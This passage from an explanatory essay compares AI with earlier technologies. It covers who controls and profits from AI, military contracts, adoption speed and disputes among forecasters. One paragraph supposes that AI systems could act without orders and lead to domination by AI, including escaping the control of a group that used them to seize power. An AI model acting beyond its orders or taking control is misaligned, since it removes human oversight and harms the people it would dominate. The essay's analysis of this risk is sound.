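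| Ordinary people's labour | Still needed, but developers aim to replace much of it | Weakens workers if developers succeed |
| Need for soldiers | Still high, but autonomous weapons could reduce it | Removes a check on rulers |
| Ease of taxing | Helps officials track income and transactions | Could fund welfare or tighten control |
| Could losers leave? | Only if some places do without it | Little escape if use becomes worldwide |

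Few organisations can afford to develop the most advanced AI. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about eightyfold in five years. According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control most leading research, with support from investors and government agencies, while China's government puts vast resources into its own effort.

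Stanford University's AI Index reported that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022 to 7 cents in late 2024. Cheap access may help a small business write letters or software, but it gives the business no say in how the next model works. Makrehchi finds the same split between access and control in earlier computing. Billions of people came to use smartphones, but two companies' operating systems ran nearly all of them.

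Rivals can often catch up quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leading closed ones. That is a far shorter lead than Europeans had in guns or ships. But unlike a captured musket, a downloaded model requires expensive chips if its owner wants to run many copies. A group that can run a million copies is more powerful than one that can run only a thousand copies of the same model. Companies could also stop publishing their models.

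Governments already want AI for war. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Private and state power may grow together because the companies developing the most capable AI also have military customers, though such contracts don't show that armies can do without soldiers.

### How AI differs from the precedents

**Speed.** According to Makrehchi, about 10% of the world's people owned a personal computer by the mid-1990s, about two decades after PCs appeared. Generative AI reached hundreds of millions of users within one or two years. A faster transition leaves less time to pass laws or retrain workers, but it could also shorten the hardship and help rivals catch up before one group becomes dominant. On balance, speed probably makes AI more dangerous than earlier technologies, because the institutions that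 spread the gains from industry took a long time to build.

Unlike a plough, AI systems that make plans and carry them out could do things that nobody ordered. The danger would then include domination by AI itself, which has no real precedent among these technologies. Kokotajlo tries to fill that gap by comparing AI with the conquistadors, who were human invaders. The same ability to act without a person could protect people if developers trained AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers have. But a group that used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, and might lose control to it.

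**Democracy and law.** Few of the people who lost out from ploughs, cavalry or power looms could vote, and most had no union, free press or independent court. Many people now have all of these, which is the best reason to expect a better result. Norway's experience with oil suggests that such institutions can survive a sudden change in where a government gets its money. But they might survive only in form. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make the final decisions but rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

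**World scale.** Farmers could sometimes move away, and some societies had time to copy the weapons of those that threatened them. If AI spreads everywhere within a few years, there may be nowhere to go, and a mistake could affect everyone at once. Worldwide reach also gives governments a reason to cooperate, as they did when they eradicated smallpox and signed treaties on nuclear weapons. But it mostly makes AI more dangerous, because cooperation is difficult, while the loss of places to escape to would be automatic.

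### Why people read the same history differently

More historical evidence might not settle these arguments. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide people who discuss AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect it to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They argue that the two groups disagree about three questions that technical knowledge can't answer: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down.

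Conclusions about AI's effects depend heavily on the time frame. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a single accelerating curve from the formation of the first chemical structures to the 2040s, when he expects humans to merge with AI. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years because he distrusts longer forecasts. The time frame also affects judgements about harm. A handloom weaver who lived from 1790 to 1850 saw his trade collapse and never recover, but a comparison of 1790 with 1950 shows an enormous improvement in ordinary people's lives.

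Views about the shape of progress are just as hard to test, and forecasters on both sides have made mistakes. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks that growth eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve of this kind to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but by 2025 about 92% of Americans were online.

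Fisher and Severini put a heavier burden of proof on transformationalists, who need an answer to all three questions. That burden is reasonable for someone who claims transformation is certain, but a government deciding whether to prepare needs only to think it likely enough to justify the cost. Fisher and Severini also leave open whether the change would be good or bad, so an optimist and a pessimist can both be transformationalists and still disagree about the plough.

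They add that believing in transformation can help bring it about. Companies and governments that consider powerful AI inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals, who then have a reason to hurry too. If enough of them act on that belief, they may develop the technology sooner and less cautiously than any of them would have chosen alone.
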